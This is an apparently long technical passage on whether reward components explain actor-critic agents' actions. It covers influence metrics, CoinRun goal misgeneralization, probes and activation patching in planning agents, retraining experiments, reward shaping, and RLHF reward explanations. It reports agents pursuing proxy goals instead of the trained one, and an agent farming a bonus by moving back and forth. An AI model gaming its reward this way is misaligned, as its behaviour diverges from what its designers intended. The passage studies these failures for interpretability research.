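The benchmark shows that an engineer can get component values from an actor–critic agent without losing performance. It measures how well the agents do their tasks, so it can't show whether the component values explain any action.

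### What the influence metric measures

For that purpose, MacGlashan and colleagues propose the influence metric, the version of removal for continuous actions that the previous section described. Their ideal definition compares the optimal policy π* with the policy that would be optimal if component i were missing from the reward:

$$I^{*}_i(s)=\big\lVert \pi^{*}(s)-\pi^{*}_{\neg i}(s)\big\rVert$$

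The bars mean the distance between the two actions. Computing this exactly would require training a new policy for each component. They therefore keep the current component values and, instead of searching for the best actions with and without component i, take one small step uphill from the action the actor chose, ā. With step size λ, the distance between the two new actions is

$$I_i(s)=\big\lVert\big(\bar a+\lambda\nabla_a Q(s,\bar a)\big)-\big(\bar a+\lambda\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\big)\big\rVert=\lambda\big\lVert\nabla_a Q(s,\bar a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\big\rVert$$

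The gradient ∇ₐ gives the slope of a value as the action changes. This is the formula in the paper, but it simplifies further. The total is a weighted sum, Q = Σ wⱼQⱼ, and Q without component i lacks only the term wᵢQᵢ. Subtracting one gradient from the other leaves

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\lVert\nabla_a Q_i(s,\bar a)\big\rVert$$

Influence is therefore the slope of one component's value at the chosen action, scaled by its weight.

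This causes trouble when the actor has done its job well. At the peak of the total value, the total slope is zero. With two components, this means

$$w_1\nabla_a Q_1(s,\bar a)=-\,w_2\nabla_a Q_2(s,\bar a)$$

so the two slopes have equal size and both components get the same influence, however much they differ in importance.

In a constructed example, the delivery robot chooses a speed a between 0 and 10. Its collision value is −9a², which is highest when the robot stands still, and its time value is −(10 − a)², which is highest at full speed. The total peaks at a speed of 1, where the collision slope is −18 and the time slope is +18. Comparing slopes therefore gives each component 50% of the influence. But removing collision would raise the best speed from 1 to 10, while removing time would lower it only from 1 to 0. Comparing these changes in the best speed gives collision nine times the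 influence of time.

With more than two components, the slopes still cancel at a peak, so no component can have more than half of the total influence. A larger share suggests that the actor isn't at the critic's peak, or that its action is at the edge of the allowed range, where the slope doesn't have to be zero. SAC's bonus for random actions has to count as a component here, since it also affects where the actor settles.

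MacGlashan and colleagues plot each component's share of the influence over time. In one run of the obstacle course, the reward for moving forward dominated except at two points. When the walker was in danger of falling into a pit, the penalty for falling dominated until the walker regained its balance. The penalty dominated again later, when the walker got stuck. They interpret this second case as a preference for standing over falling when the walker can't move forward.

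Such patterns can help diagnose problems in training. Early in training on this course, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for progress, and in many episodes the walker hardly moved. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they reduced its weight to 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1 during training. Over ten runs, agents trained this way made significantly more progress early on.

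But for a trained robot, the formula uses only the critic's values and the action the actor chose. Suppose one robot turns because it sees people and another because it sees a yellow stripe. If they have identical critics and choose the same steering angle, the formula will assign every component the same influence for both. The metric describes how the critic would push the actor in another training update, which may be unrelated to what made the actor choose this action.

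MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that methods that improve the policy using the rewards it collected have a "weaker link" between component values and decisions. SAC's actor follows the slopes of its critic during training. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular alternative, the actor learns from the difference between the collected rewards and the critic's predictions. PPO's critic also usually rates situations, not actions, so it has no slope with respect to the action to put into the formula. Under both methods, the link between component values and decisions is absent while the robot is acting.

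### An actor and a critic with different goals

Training doesn't always teach the actor and the critic the same thing, so the critic may be a poor guide to the actor. Langosco, Koch and colleagues found an example of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin, which ends the episode. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin beside a wall at the right-hand end. The actor and the critic shared a trunk.

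When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

They then tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped the pixels that the critic's output was most sensitive to, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat the maps as weaker evidence because the coin might still have had some effect on the value.

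So far, both networks could have learned to treat the wall as the goal. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, the researchers built levels where it could pass through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent that followed those values would have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

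The actor's choices at the wall didn't follow the critic's values, whether the actor had a goal or only a habit of moving right. This happened in one game, in levels unlike those used in training, so it doesn't show how often actors and critics diverge. But an engineer would have had trouble noticing the problem in ordinary levels, where moving right, reaching the wall and collecting the coin all require much the same moves. In those levels, an explanation based on the critic would fit the actor's behaviour well.

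Later studies have reproduced the actor's mistake. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. That is barely more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent, a rate that indicates how often an agent collects the coin just by passing it.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. It rarely asked at the misplaced coin and did so most often at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. The researchers then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The controller given the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the agent's internal activity asked 6.1% of the time with a coin visible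 and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all. If so, the coin can't have caused its moves. The evidence is indirect, though, because ledges might have been easier for the second controller to use. Both studies tested the actor and not the critic, so they don't replicate the split between the two.

An actor can also pursue something that is missing from its current reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then retrained many of them on a different object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences for features of the first object persisted after retraining, even when the second object didn't share those features. If the delivery robot had been retrained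 in a similar way, a chart of its current reward components would have no bar for the old goal.

Even inferring the actor's goal from its behaviour can be wrong. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined agents that seemed to prefer objects of a certain shape. The preference depended on which colour channel of the image each agent happened to use to detect its goal.

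### Why the two networks learn different things

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an actor needs features that help it choose actions, while a critic needs features that help it predict future reward. If the two share a trunk and the critic's training dominates, the shared features may be good for predicting reward but poor for choosing actions.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the actor and critic need different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line, accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. The actor only needs information about whether the current part is defective, while the critic has to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left. A summary containing only what the critic needs would not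 be enough for the actor, because two situations with the same expected reward can require different actions.

They then measured what the networks represent in agents trained with PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. The table compares how much information the actor and the critic carried with separate networks and with a shared one.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
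|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |

The first two rows show the specialisation the researchers expected. The last row is more surprising, because nothing trained the separate actor to predict reward. They found that, during training, the critic had steered the agent towards situations that contained more information about future reward. The actor did not extract a significantly different share of the available information. An actor can therefore contain information about future reward without having learned to predict that reward or use the information.

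### Explanation models trained beside the policy

Some researchers train a separate model only to explain the agent. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues train *influence predictors*, one for each source of reward, on the same experience as the agent. These are unrelated to the influence metric. When a user asks why the agent didn't take some other action, the system simulates both paths, compares the predictors' values along them and fills in a sentence. One such explanation is that the agent would fear falling down the stairs if it went up, and that going down feels safer.

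For reward source c, the predictor learns from the rule

$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=|r^{c}_{t+1}|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

Taking the maximum assumes that the next action is the best one for that source alone, the same problem that made HRA's values inaccurate. The absolute value also turns penalties into positive numbers, so the predictor for a hazard predicts values as if the agent will head straight for it, and its output mainly measures how close the hazard is. In the paper's first experiment γ was 0.5, so a penalty of 1 had a value of 1 when it was one step away and about 0.06 when it was five steps away, even if the agent would never have gone near it.

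The researchers tested faithfulness by measuring how closely the predictors agreed with the agent. In a small grid world, they added up the predictors' values for each action, counting hazards as negative, and the action with the highest total matched the agent's action 72% of the time. A classifier trained on the predictors' values reached 76%. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one predictor's value was above a threshold. In a second game, similar to Minecraft, the combined predictors differed from the agent's own value estimates by an average of 3.13% over nine runs.

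Under the critic test, deleting every influence predictor would leave the agent's actions unchanged, because the predictors don't guide it during or after training. High agreement can make them useful for forecasting the agent's actions, but as with the yellow-stripe robot, an explanation can predict actions accurately and still give the wrong cause. The 3.13% figure is even weaker evidence of why the actor acted, because it measures agreement with a critic that the actor doesn't use to choose actions.

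### Look for the outcome inside the actor

An explanation can still succeed for a robot with a separate actor if the actor itself represents the outcome and uses it. The Sokoban experiments described earlier used a probe first and then an intervention, a recipe that *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) also follows. For the delivery robot, it could work like this:

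1. Save many scenes at junctions. Force the robot to go straight on in each, and record whether it later receives a collision penalty. Ordinary logs would contain too few such cases, because the robot usually avoids crowded corridors.
2. Train a linear probe to predict those penalties from the actor's inner activity. Train a second probe on the raw observations, and check that the first predicts better at new junctions.
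3. Take a matched pair of scenes, identical except for a pedestrian.
4. Use activation patching, as in the earlier procedure, to put activity from the scene with the pedestrian into the empty scene, but replace only the part that the probe reads.
5. Do the same in reverse, putting the value from the empty scene into the scene with the pedestrian.
6. Repeat both swaps with random directions of activity, changing the activity by the same amount.
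7. Average the change in the probability of a detour over many pairs. For continuous actions such as steering angles, measure how far the actor's average action moves.

If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activity in a layer, step 4 replaces h in the empty scene with

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{empty}}+\big[u\cdot(h_{\text{pedestrian}}-h_{\text{empty}})\big]\,u$$

This changes the activity only along the direction that the probe reads. The results might look like this, in a constructed example:

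| Change | Chance of a detour, empty corridor | Chance of a detour, pedestrian in view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| Critic's collision estimate swapped | 10% | 90% |
| Actor's collision representation swapped | 50% | 80% |
| Random direction swapped | 12% | 89% |

The pedestrian's total effect is 80 percentage points, and none of it goes through the critic. Inserting the actor's collision representation into the empty scene adds 40 points, far more than inserting a random direction does, so this representation can make the robot turn. But removing it when a pedestrian is in view takes away only 10 points, so something else in the actor also responds to pedestrians and is nearly enough to produce the full effect by itself. "It turned because it predicted a collision" is therefore partly right, and a report should give both the insertion and removal results.

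The engineer still has to check what the representation responds to. As with the collision estimate, they can use the four scenes from the previous section, with and without people and with and without a stripe.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

Researchers have found representations of this kind in networks that play games. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* describes a 2024 study of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program. A probe could read the best move several turns ahead from the program's policy network, and in certain positions the network's output depended on that representation. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this work to how the network processes longer plans and alternative moves. The probing method has to suit the task. Chess has a fixed board, but the number of possible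 next stops on a delivery route varies, so the routing study uses a probe that ranks the available stops.

The Sokoban agent studied by Bush and colleagues is especially relevant because its type of network has both an actor and a critic. Editing the agent's internal plan changed its route. During the first 50 million training steps, the probes began to decode the agent's plans well at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a second game and in a different type of network, but whether agents in general learn to plan remains an open question.

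Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the same type of agent plans. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid that matches the layout of the board. In many of them, high activity on a square means the agent plans to move, or push a box, from that square in a particular direction. The researchers identified 59 such path channels by inspection. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

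They also edited channels on 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. This worked more than 98% of the time when they edited the channels that hold the next action, and 86.3% of the time when they edited the channels for planned box pushes.

Their most important finding for reward-component explanations concerns the 0.1 penalty for each step. The agent usually takes short routes, so a reward difference explanation would show an advantage on step cost, and that bar could be perfectly accurate. But the network's path channels don't encode longer plans with lower values. The network extends its plans a few squares at a time, from the boxes and from the targets. Shorter plans usually connect first, and the first strong connection suppresses the others.

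To test this, the researchers gave the agent a choice between a route of 13 squares and one of 7, and edited its memory so that each plan had two squares left to fill in. The agent chose the longer route. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter one, it chose the shorter route. The step penalty favoured the shorter route by the same amount both times, so the agent's choice changed because of how close each plan was to completion.

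"It took the short route because of the step penalty" may therefore be true of the agent's training even if the agent did not weigh the cost of each route. The researchers think the critic probably estimates value by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the plan causes both the action and the critic's estimate of step cost, and the estimate does not affect the action.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four more networks that they trained independently. But they can't yet explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan for no good reason.

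### How probes and swaps can mislead

A probe can detect information that the actor doesn't use. The risk is greater when the actor and the critic share a trunk, because training the critic adds information about future reward to the trunk. A probe there may predict collisions very well from information that only the critic uses. The engineer should therefore make the swap only in the copy of the activity that goes to the actor. Separate networks reduce this risk but don't remove it, since Garcin and colleagues found information about future reward in separate actors too.

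Probes can also miss part of what the actor uses. Taufeeque and colleagues compared their channels with probes from earlier work on the same kind of network. Edits along the probes' directions for the agent's own movements succeeded 20.7% of the time, against 53.2% for edits to the corresponding channels. They explain that the probes gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. The 53.2% figure probably understates the channels' role, because these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. A weak result from a swap may therefore mean that the probe found the wrong direction, or that the engineer tested scenes in which the representation doesn't affect the action.

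Backup pathways cause a similar underestimate. The Sokoban network has six channels for pushing boxes downwards. Three of them hold pushes planned for the distant future and can pass them to the short-term channels when they are due. Silencing only one of the six might therefore have little effect, even though the network depends on the plan. Erasing the memory of a random 37 of the 59 path channels reduced the share of solved levels by 41.3%, so the plan is spread over many of them. For the delivery robot, the engineer should look for other directions from which a probe can still predict collisions after the first swap, and then swap them together.

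If the robot still turns after all of these swaps, the engineer has good evidence that the representations they found aren't necessary for the turn. But the actor might store a prediction of the collision in a form that no linear probe can read. This is less likely if a yellow stripe changes the actor's choice but people in the corridor don't.

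## Retrain without the component

The training reading of "because" can be true even if nothing in the robot's actor predicts a collision, since the penalty may have left only a habit of turning. Editing the finished network can't test this reading, so the engineer has to train other robots without the penalty and compare them.

### Compare policies at fixed states

Two robots trained on the same reward can still differ by chance. A *seed* is the number that fixes a network's starting weights and every random choice in its training. Let $\pi_{w,k}(a\mid s)$ be the probability of action a in state s under the policy that results from component weight w and seed k. The component's training effect is

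$$\mathrm{TE}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_k\big[\pi_{1,k}(a\mid s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_k\big[\pi_{0,k}(a\mid s)\big]$$

A weight of 1 is the component's usual weight, and 0 removes it. Both terms use the same saved state. Logs of normal operation won't do, because robots trained without the penalty also go to different places, so the logs mix up what the robots do with where they are. A reasonable design has five steps:

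1. Keep the algorithm, the training buildings and the length of training the same, and change only the component's weight. If the algorithm rescales rewards automatically, fix the scale, because removing a large penalty would otherwise magnify the other components.
2. Train at several weights, such as 0, ½, 1 and 2.
3. Use the same list of seeds at every weight.
4. Choose the test states before looking at any results.
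5. Report the effect and its error bar for each state separately.

Setting the weight to zero is an extreme change. A robot trained with no collision penalty may learn to push through crowds, and then it will behave differently almost everywhere. An engineer who wants to know what a slightly heavier penalty would do needs results from weights near the usual one. A turning rate that rises steadily with the weight is also better evidence than a single difference between two weights.

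Matched seeds give each pair of robots the same starting network. They help less than shared random numbers do in a short simulation, because small differences in early updates grow until the two runs have little in common. The engineer still needs many runs. Suppose 9 of 10 robots trained with the penalty turn at the junction, and 5 of 10 trained without it do. The effect is 0.4, but its error bar extends from about 0.03 to 0.77. With 40 robots in each group and the same rates, it would extend from about 0.22 to 0.58. Testing the original 20 robots on thousands more visits wouldn't narrow the error bar, because the uncertainty comes from the number of training runs.

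Seed noise can be large in experiments with this kind of design. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained 160 agents to cross small grid worlds, with ten seeds per condition, and varied the reward while keeping the training settings fixed. They registered their main comparisons in advance. To compare two groups of ten, they checked all 184,756 ways of dividing the 20 runs in half and counted how many produced a difference at least as large as the one observed. On one task, agents trained without any bonus had an average score of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.32 between seeds. Someone who trained only one agent per reward could easily have ranked two rewards in the wrong order.

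Averaging over states can hide an effect too. If the penalty makes robots turn more often at crowded junctions and less often at empty ones, the changes may average to zero.

The training effect describes a training procedure, and the robot in the building is only one product of it. In the example with 10 robots per group, half of those trained without the penalty turned anyway. If those rates are right, the penalty made the difference for at least 44% of the robots that turn, (0.9 − 0.5)/0.9, but nobody can say whether this robot is one of them. Repeating its training with the same seed and no penalty would give one answer, but a trivial change, such as a weight of 0.999, might also reverse that answer.

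The robots may have learned to detour from the collision penalty even if its training effect is zero. They lose time when they wait behind pedestrians, so without the collision penalty they could learn the same detour from the time penalty. To find such backups, the engineer has to remove components in pairs, as with component values, but here each extra pair requires another set of training runs.

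### Separate the data from the updates

A penalty can shape a policy by changing what the agent tries. A robot penalized for a few early bumps may stop entering corridors and so learn little about them. The penalty also changes what the agent learns from the same experience, because a bump leads to a different update when it is penalized.

This is a mediation problem in which the penalty is the cause, the training data are the mediator and the finished policy is the outcome. If the engineer records every reward component separately at every step, a program can recompute the total reward of an old experience with or without the penalty. Training two learners on the same fixed record, one with the penalty and one without, isolates the effect of the updates. Swapping the records, so that each learner trains on experience that the other kind of robot collected, isolates the effect of the data.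 In this constructed example, the numbers are the share of robots that turn at the junction:

| | Learns without the penalty | Learns with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Data from robots trained without it | 20% | 70% |
| Data from robots trained with it | 30% | 90% |

The total effect is 70 percentage points. Changing only the updates adds 50, changing only the data adds 10, and the remaining 10 appear only when both change.

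The swap works well with algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as SAC, but poorly with PPO, which is designed to learn from data collected by its current policy. Even with SAC, a learner that can't try the actions it prefers gets no feedback to correct its estimates of them, so it may overrate actions that the record rarely contains. Every learner should train on another robot's record, including in the two cells where the rewards match, so that this problem affects all cells of the table equally.

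### The walker that stood still

The two-legged walker on the obstacle course is a real case in which a penalty seems to have affected training by changing the data the agent collected. As described earlier, MacGlashan and colleagues got more early progress by raising the weight of the fall penalty from 0.01 to 1 during training. They suspected that exploration was the problem, because a walker that moves at random is far more likely to fall over than to get anywhere. With the ordinary weight, the agents' early predictions of reward for forward progress were close to zero. An agent that stands still avoids the penalty but gets no experience of walking.

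Such a schedule is easy to run when the agent learns a separate value for each component. The weight is applied only when the agent adds the component values together, so the critic could keep learning the full, unweighted value of the fall component while that component had almost no effect on the actor. In an ordinary agent, changing the weight would change what the critic had to predict.

The result shows that the timing of the penalty affects early learning, but not that the finished policy acts differently in any state. The measure was average forward progress over the first 200,000 training steps, and agents with the ordinary weight eventually learned good policies too.

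How strongly the result supports the exploration account depends on how fast the weight rose, and the paper is inconsistent about this. According to its text, the weight came close to 1 after a million steps. In that case, the penalty for falling was low for much of the measured period, and some of the extra progress may have come from walkers that lunged forward because of this. But the printed formula and constants would bring the weight to 0.96 about 5,000 steps after it starts to rise. Nearly all of the measured progress would then have happened under almost the full penalty, which would be much better evidence that early experience made the difference. A data swap would help to settle this. If a learner with the full penalty from the start makes the same progress when it trains on the scheduled walkers' experience, the penalty was slowing its progress by limiting what it tried.

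### A bonus with a bar of zero

Shaping rewards can have a large training effect even when the reward difference explanation (RDX) correctly shows nothing. The standard kind uses a *potential* Φ, a score for each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ earns

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The value of this component is easy to work out. Over an episode of T steps, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

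$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) notes that the potential has to be zero in terminal states. The discounted shaping rewards in an episode then sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. The component's true value is therefore −Φ(s) for every action, so under any policy its bar in the RDX is zero for every pair of actions, and the minimal sufficient explanation never includes it. Engineers can use this to test a critic, because any nonzero bar for a potential-based component must be an estimation error.

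*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that such a bonus never changes which policy is optimal, and that no other added bonus can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment. But the theorem covers only the optimal policy, not what an agent has learned when training stops. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that the bonus produces the same updates as starting the agent's Q-values from the potential. The bonus therefore works like a first guess, which can persist in states the agent has seldom visited.

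For an agent with a separate actor, the effect depends on errors in the critic. Many such agents adjust the actor using the *temporal-difference error*, which compares the critic's value for a state with the reward that arrives plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Suppose the critic has learned the correct values for the shaped reward, V′ = V − Φ. Then

$$\delta'=r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma V'(s')-V'(s)=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)=\delta$$

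and the bonus has no influence on the actor's updates. Until then, the bonus can push the actor around. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment, the critic saw only the squares near the agent while the potential depended on the whole map, so it may never have been able to learn these values exactly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, names estimated critics, stored experience and normalised rewards as features of modern training that affect whether guarantees about shaping survive.

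Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much difference this makes. In one of their tasks, a line of lava with a single opening separates the agent from its goal, and touching the lava ends the episode. They compared potentials based on the shortest safe path and on straight-line distance. They also tried a bonus that pays for every step closer to the goal and takes nothing back for a step away. These are the averages over ten agents with the wider of two fields of view:

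| Bonus | Accurate RDX bar | Success averaged over training | Final success | Early episodes that end in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.56 | 76% | 23% |
| Shortest-path potential | About 0 | 0.84 | 93% | 29% |
| Straight-line potential | About 0 | 0.45 | 61% | 53% |
| Pays for progress, never takes it back | Not generally 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 8% |

The bars for the two potentials are not exactly zero because some episodes hit a time limit before reaching an end state. The shortest-path potential sped up learning, although the comparison with no bonus only just reached significance (p = 0.0499); the evidence was clearer in a repeat with a narrower view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential didn't reliably change learning speed, but more than twice as many early episodes ended in lava.

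The deaths happen because the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. The potentials here are negative everywhere else, so any step that ends the episode gives a positive bonus. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gives about +0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward gives about +0.12. The discounted bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same total either way, so dying is never the best plan, but an agent early in training hasn't yet learned this.

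The bonus that is never taken back fails for a different reason. An agent can collect it forever by moving back and forth between two squares, which is worth about 2.0 in discounted reward, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with it on two tasks learned to reach the goal. In this case, an accurate RDX would reveal the problem.

It is hard to guess from a bonus's form whether it will help or hurt training. On an easier task with the narrower view, 3 of 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 trained without a bonus did. The researchers suspected that the cause was a small reward this potential gives on every step, even when the agent stands still. They shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown.

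On the lava task, the shortest-path potential probably helped by changing the data the agent collected during training. Without a bonus, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent had crossed the lava line, so these agents were mostly failing to find the opening. However, the experiment didn't swap data between agents, and it measured success on whole maps, not the choice of action at fixed states.

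### What the shaping bars mean in Lunar Lander

Two of the studies discussed earlier found that shaping rewards dominate in Lunar Lander. If this shaping were potential-based, accurate bars for it would be zero, and the finding would be evidence of bad estimates. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* gives each state a score that falls with distance from the pad, speed and tilt, and rises by 10 for each leg on the ground. The shaping reward at each step is the new score minus the old one. This is not quite potential-based, however, because the new score isn't multiplied by the agent's discount factor, which the game has no access to.

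The missing factor leaves something behind. The bonus splits into a potential-based part and a remainder:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

Both studies used γ = 0.99, so a state with a score of −100 adds a remainder of −1 per step. That is small, but larger than the 0.3 penalty for firing the main engine for one step.

The ending matters as well. When the craft lands or crashes, the game replaces that step's whole reward with +100 or −100, so the potential never returns to zero. If the craft passes through n more states before the final step, the value of the shaping component is

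$$Q_{\text{shape}}(s,a)=-\Phi(s)+\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma^{k-1}\Phi(s_k)+\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)\Big]$$

The weights on the later scores add up to 1, so the bracket is a weighted average of the scores the craft will have on its way down. The shaping bar is the difference between two such averages. The same holds separately for distance, speed, tilt and leg contact, since each has its own part of the score.

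The shaping bar can easily outweigh the landing bar, as a constructed example shows. Suppose firing the engine keeps the craft's score 20 points higher for the next 50 steps, after which both actions lead to the same descent. The shaping bar is then 20 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), or about 7.9. If firing also brings a landing forward from 100 steps away to 95, the landing bar is only about 1.9. The crash bar is zero if the craft lands safely either way.

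Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised by the large shaping bars near the pad, where they thought avoiding a crash should matter most. Their agent added component values, so the shaping estimates did decide its choice, but that doesn't mean it was neglecting the task. A competent policy can usually recover from a single wrong step, so the landing and crash bars almost cancel. The velocity bar also includes some of the points lost in a crash. If the craft hits the ground with a score of −100, the last term in the formula subtracts up to 100 points on top of the crash penalty.

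In the other report, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged their influence metric over ten Lunar Lander runs. Position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training, which the researchers took as a sign of "possible overreliance on shaping rewards". The crash penalty's influence started high and then fell, as expected once the agent rarely risks a crash. Exact potential-based shaping would have no influence by this metric, since −Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action. The influence they measured must therefore come from the remainder, the missing return to zero, and errors in the critic.

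Neither study retrained agents without the shaping, so neither measured its training effect. An engineer could do so with three versions of the game:

| Version | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|
| Original shaping | Baseline |
| Exact potential-based shaping, with zero potential at the end | Against the original: the effect of the remainder and the ending |
| No shaping | Against exact shaping: the effect of a bonus whose accurate bar is zero |

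If the shaping bars stay large in the second version, the critic is wrong. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* returns the reward in four parts, one for crashing or landing, one for shaping and two for fuel, so removing the shaping takes one line of code.

### Explaining a response by its reward

The same question applies to language models on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to score responses from those comparisons. The language model is then trained to get high scores while staying close to its starting version. Once deployed, it normally writes responses without the reward model, so the scores can explain a response only through their effect on training, unless the language model has learned to predict what a grader would reward.

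In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to explain why a trained model gives a bad response. They argue that if the model gave the response, the reward model must have scored it highly, so "it suffices" to explain the high score. They search the reward model's training data for human comparisons that resemble the response and whose features have a weighted average as close as possible to the response's features.

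The first step of the argument fails even for a perfectly trained model. With reward r, starting model π₀ and a parameter β that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting version, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a constructed case, the starting model gives an evasive answer 90% of the time and a direct one 10% of the time. The reward model scores them 0 and 1, and β is 1. After training, the evasive answer still appears 77% of the time, although the reward model prefers the direct one and training made the evasive answer rarer. "It was evasive because evasion has a high reward" would be false. Taking logarithms shows what the reward does explain:

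$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

The reward accounts for the change in a response's probability, so anyone who explains a response by its reward should first check that training made the response more likely. Liu and colleagues also make a weaker version of their claim, that a high reward makes a response more likely, so the comparisons behind the reward contribute indirectly to the response. That is reasonable as a claim about training, but it doesn't establish how much the comparisons contributed.

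The direct test would be to retrain without the comparisons the method picks out. Liu and colleagues reject this because it is expensive and because those comparisons may help with other prompts. They instead reverse the reward model's learning on those comparisons, then train the language model further on the prompts that had produced bad responses. On those prompts, judges preferred the new model's responses to the old model's in 69% to 81% of cases. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the explanations are correct.

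The improvement is useful and carries over to prompts the method had not seen. But it is weak evidence for the explanations, because extra training on the failed prompts could help no matter which comparisons the reward model unlearned. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen comparisons would provide a baseline. The prompts were also chosen because the old responses scored badly, so if the judges saw those same responses, even a fresh sample from the unchanged model would tend to beat them.

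*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes on the narrower task of explaining the reward model's scores. Its system compares two responses and proposes a behaviour that the reward model may be rewarding. A language model adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both again. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. The system then trains on its own successes and failures. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of its explanations passed, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o.

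These edits are interventions, so they support causal claims about the reward model as long as they change little else. They don't show whether a language model trained on those scores picked up the behaviour. To test that, an engineer could train two language models from the same starting point, one on the original reward model and one on a version with the preference removed, and compare how often each shows the behaviour on a fixed set of prompts.

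In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected a language model's responses to the same prompts from before and after RLHF, and trained a new reward network to identify the post-RLHF responses. By the equation above, the network's scores should track how much more likely RLHF made each response. They then split the scores into readable features, such as padding or stock refusal phrases. As a check, they trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of the original RLHF model in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

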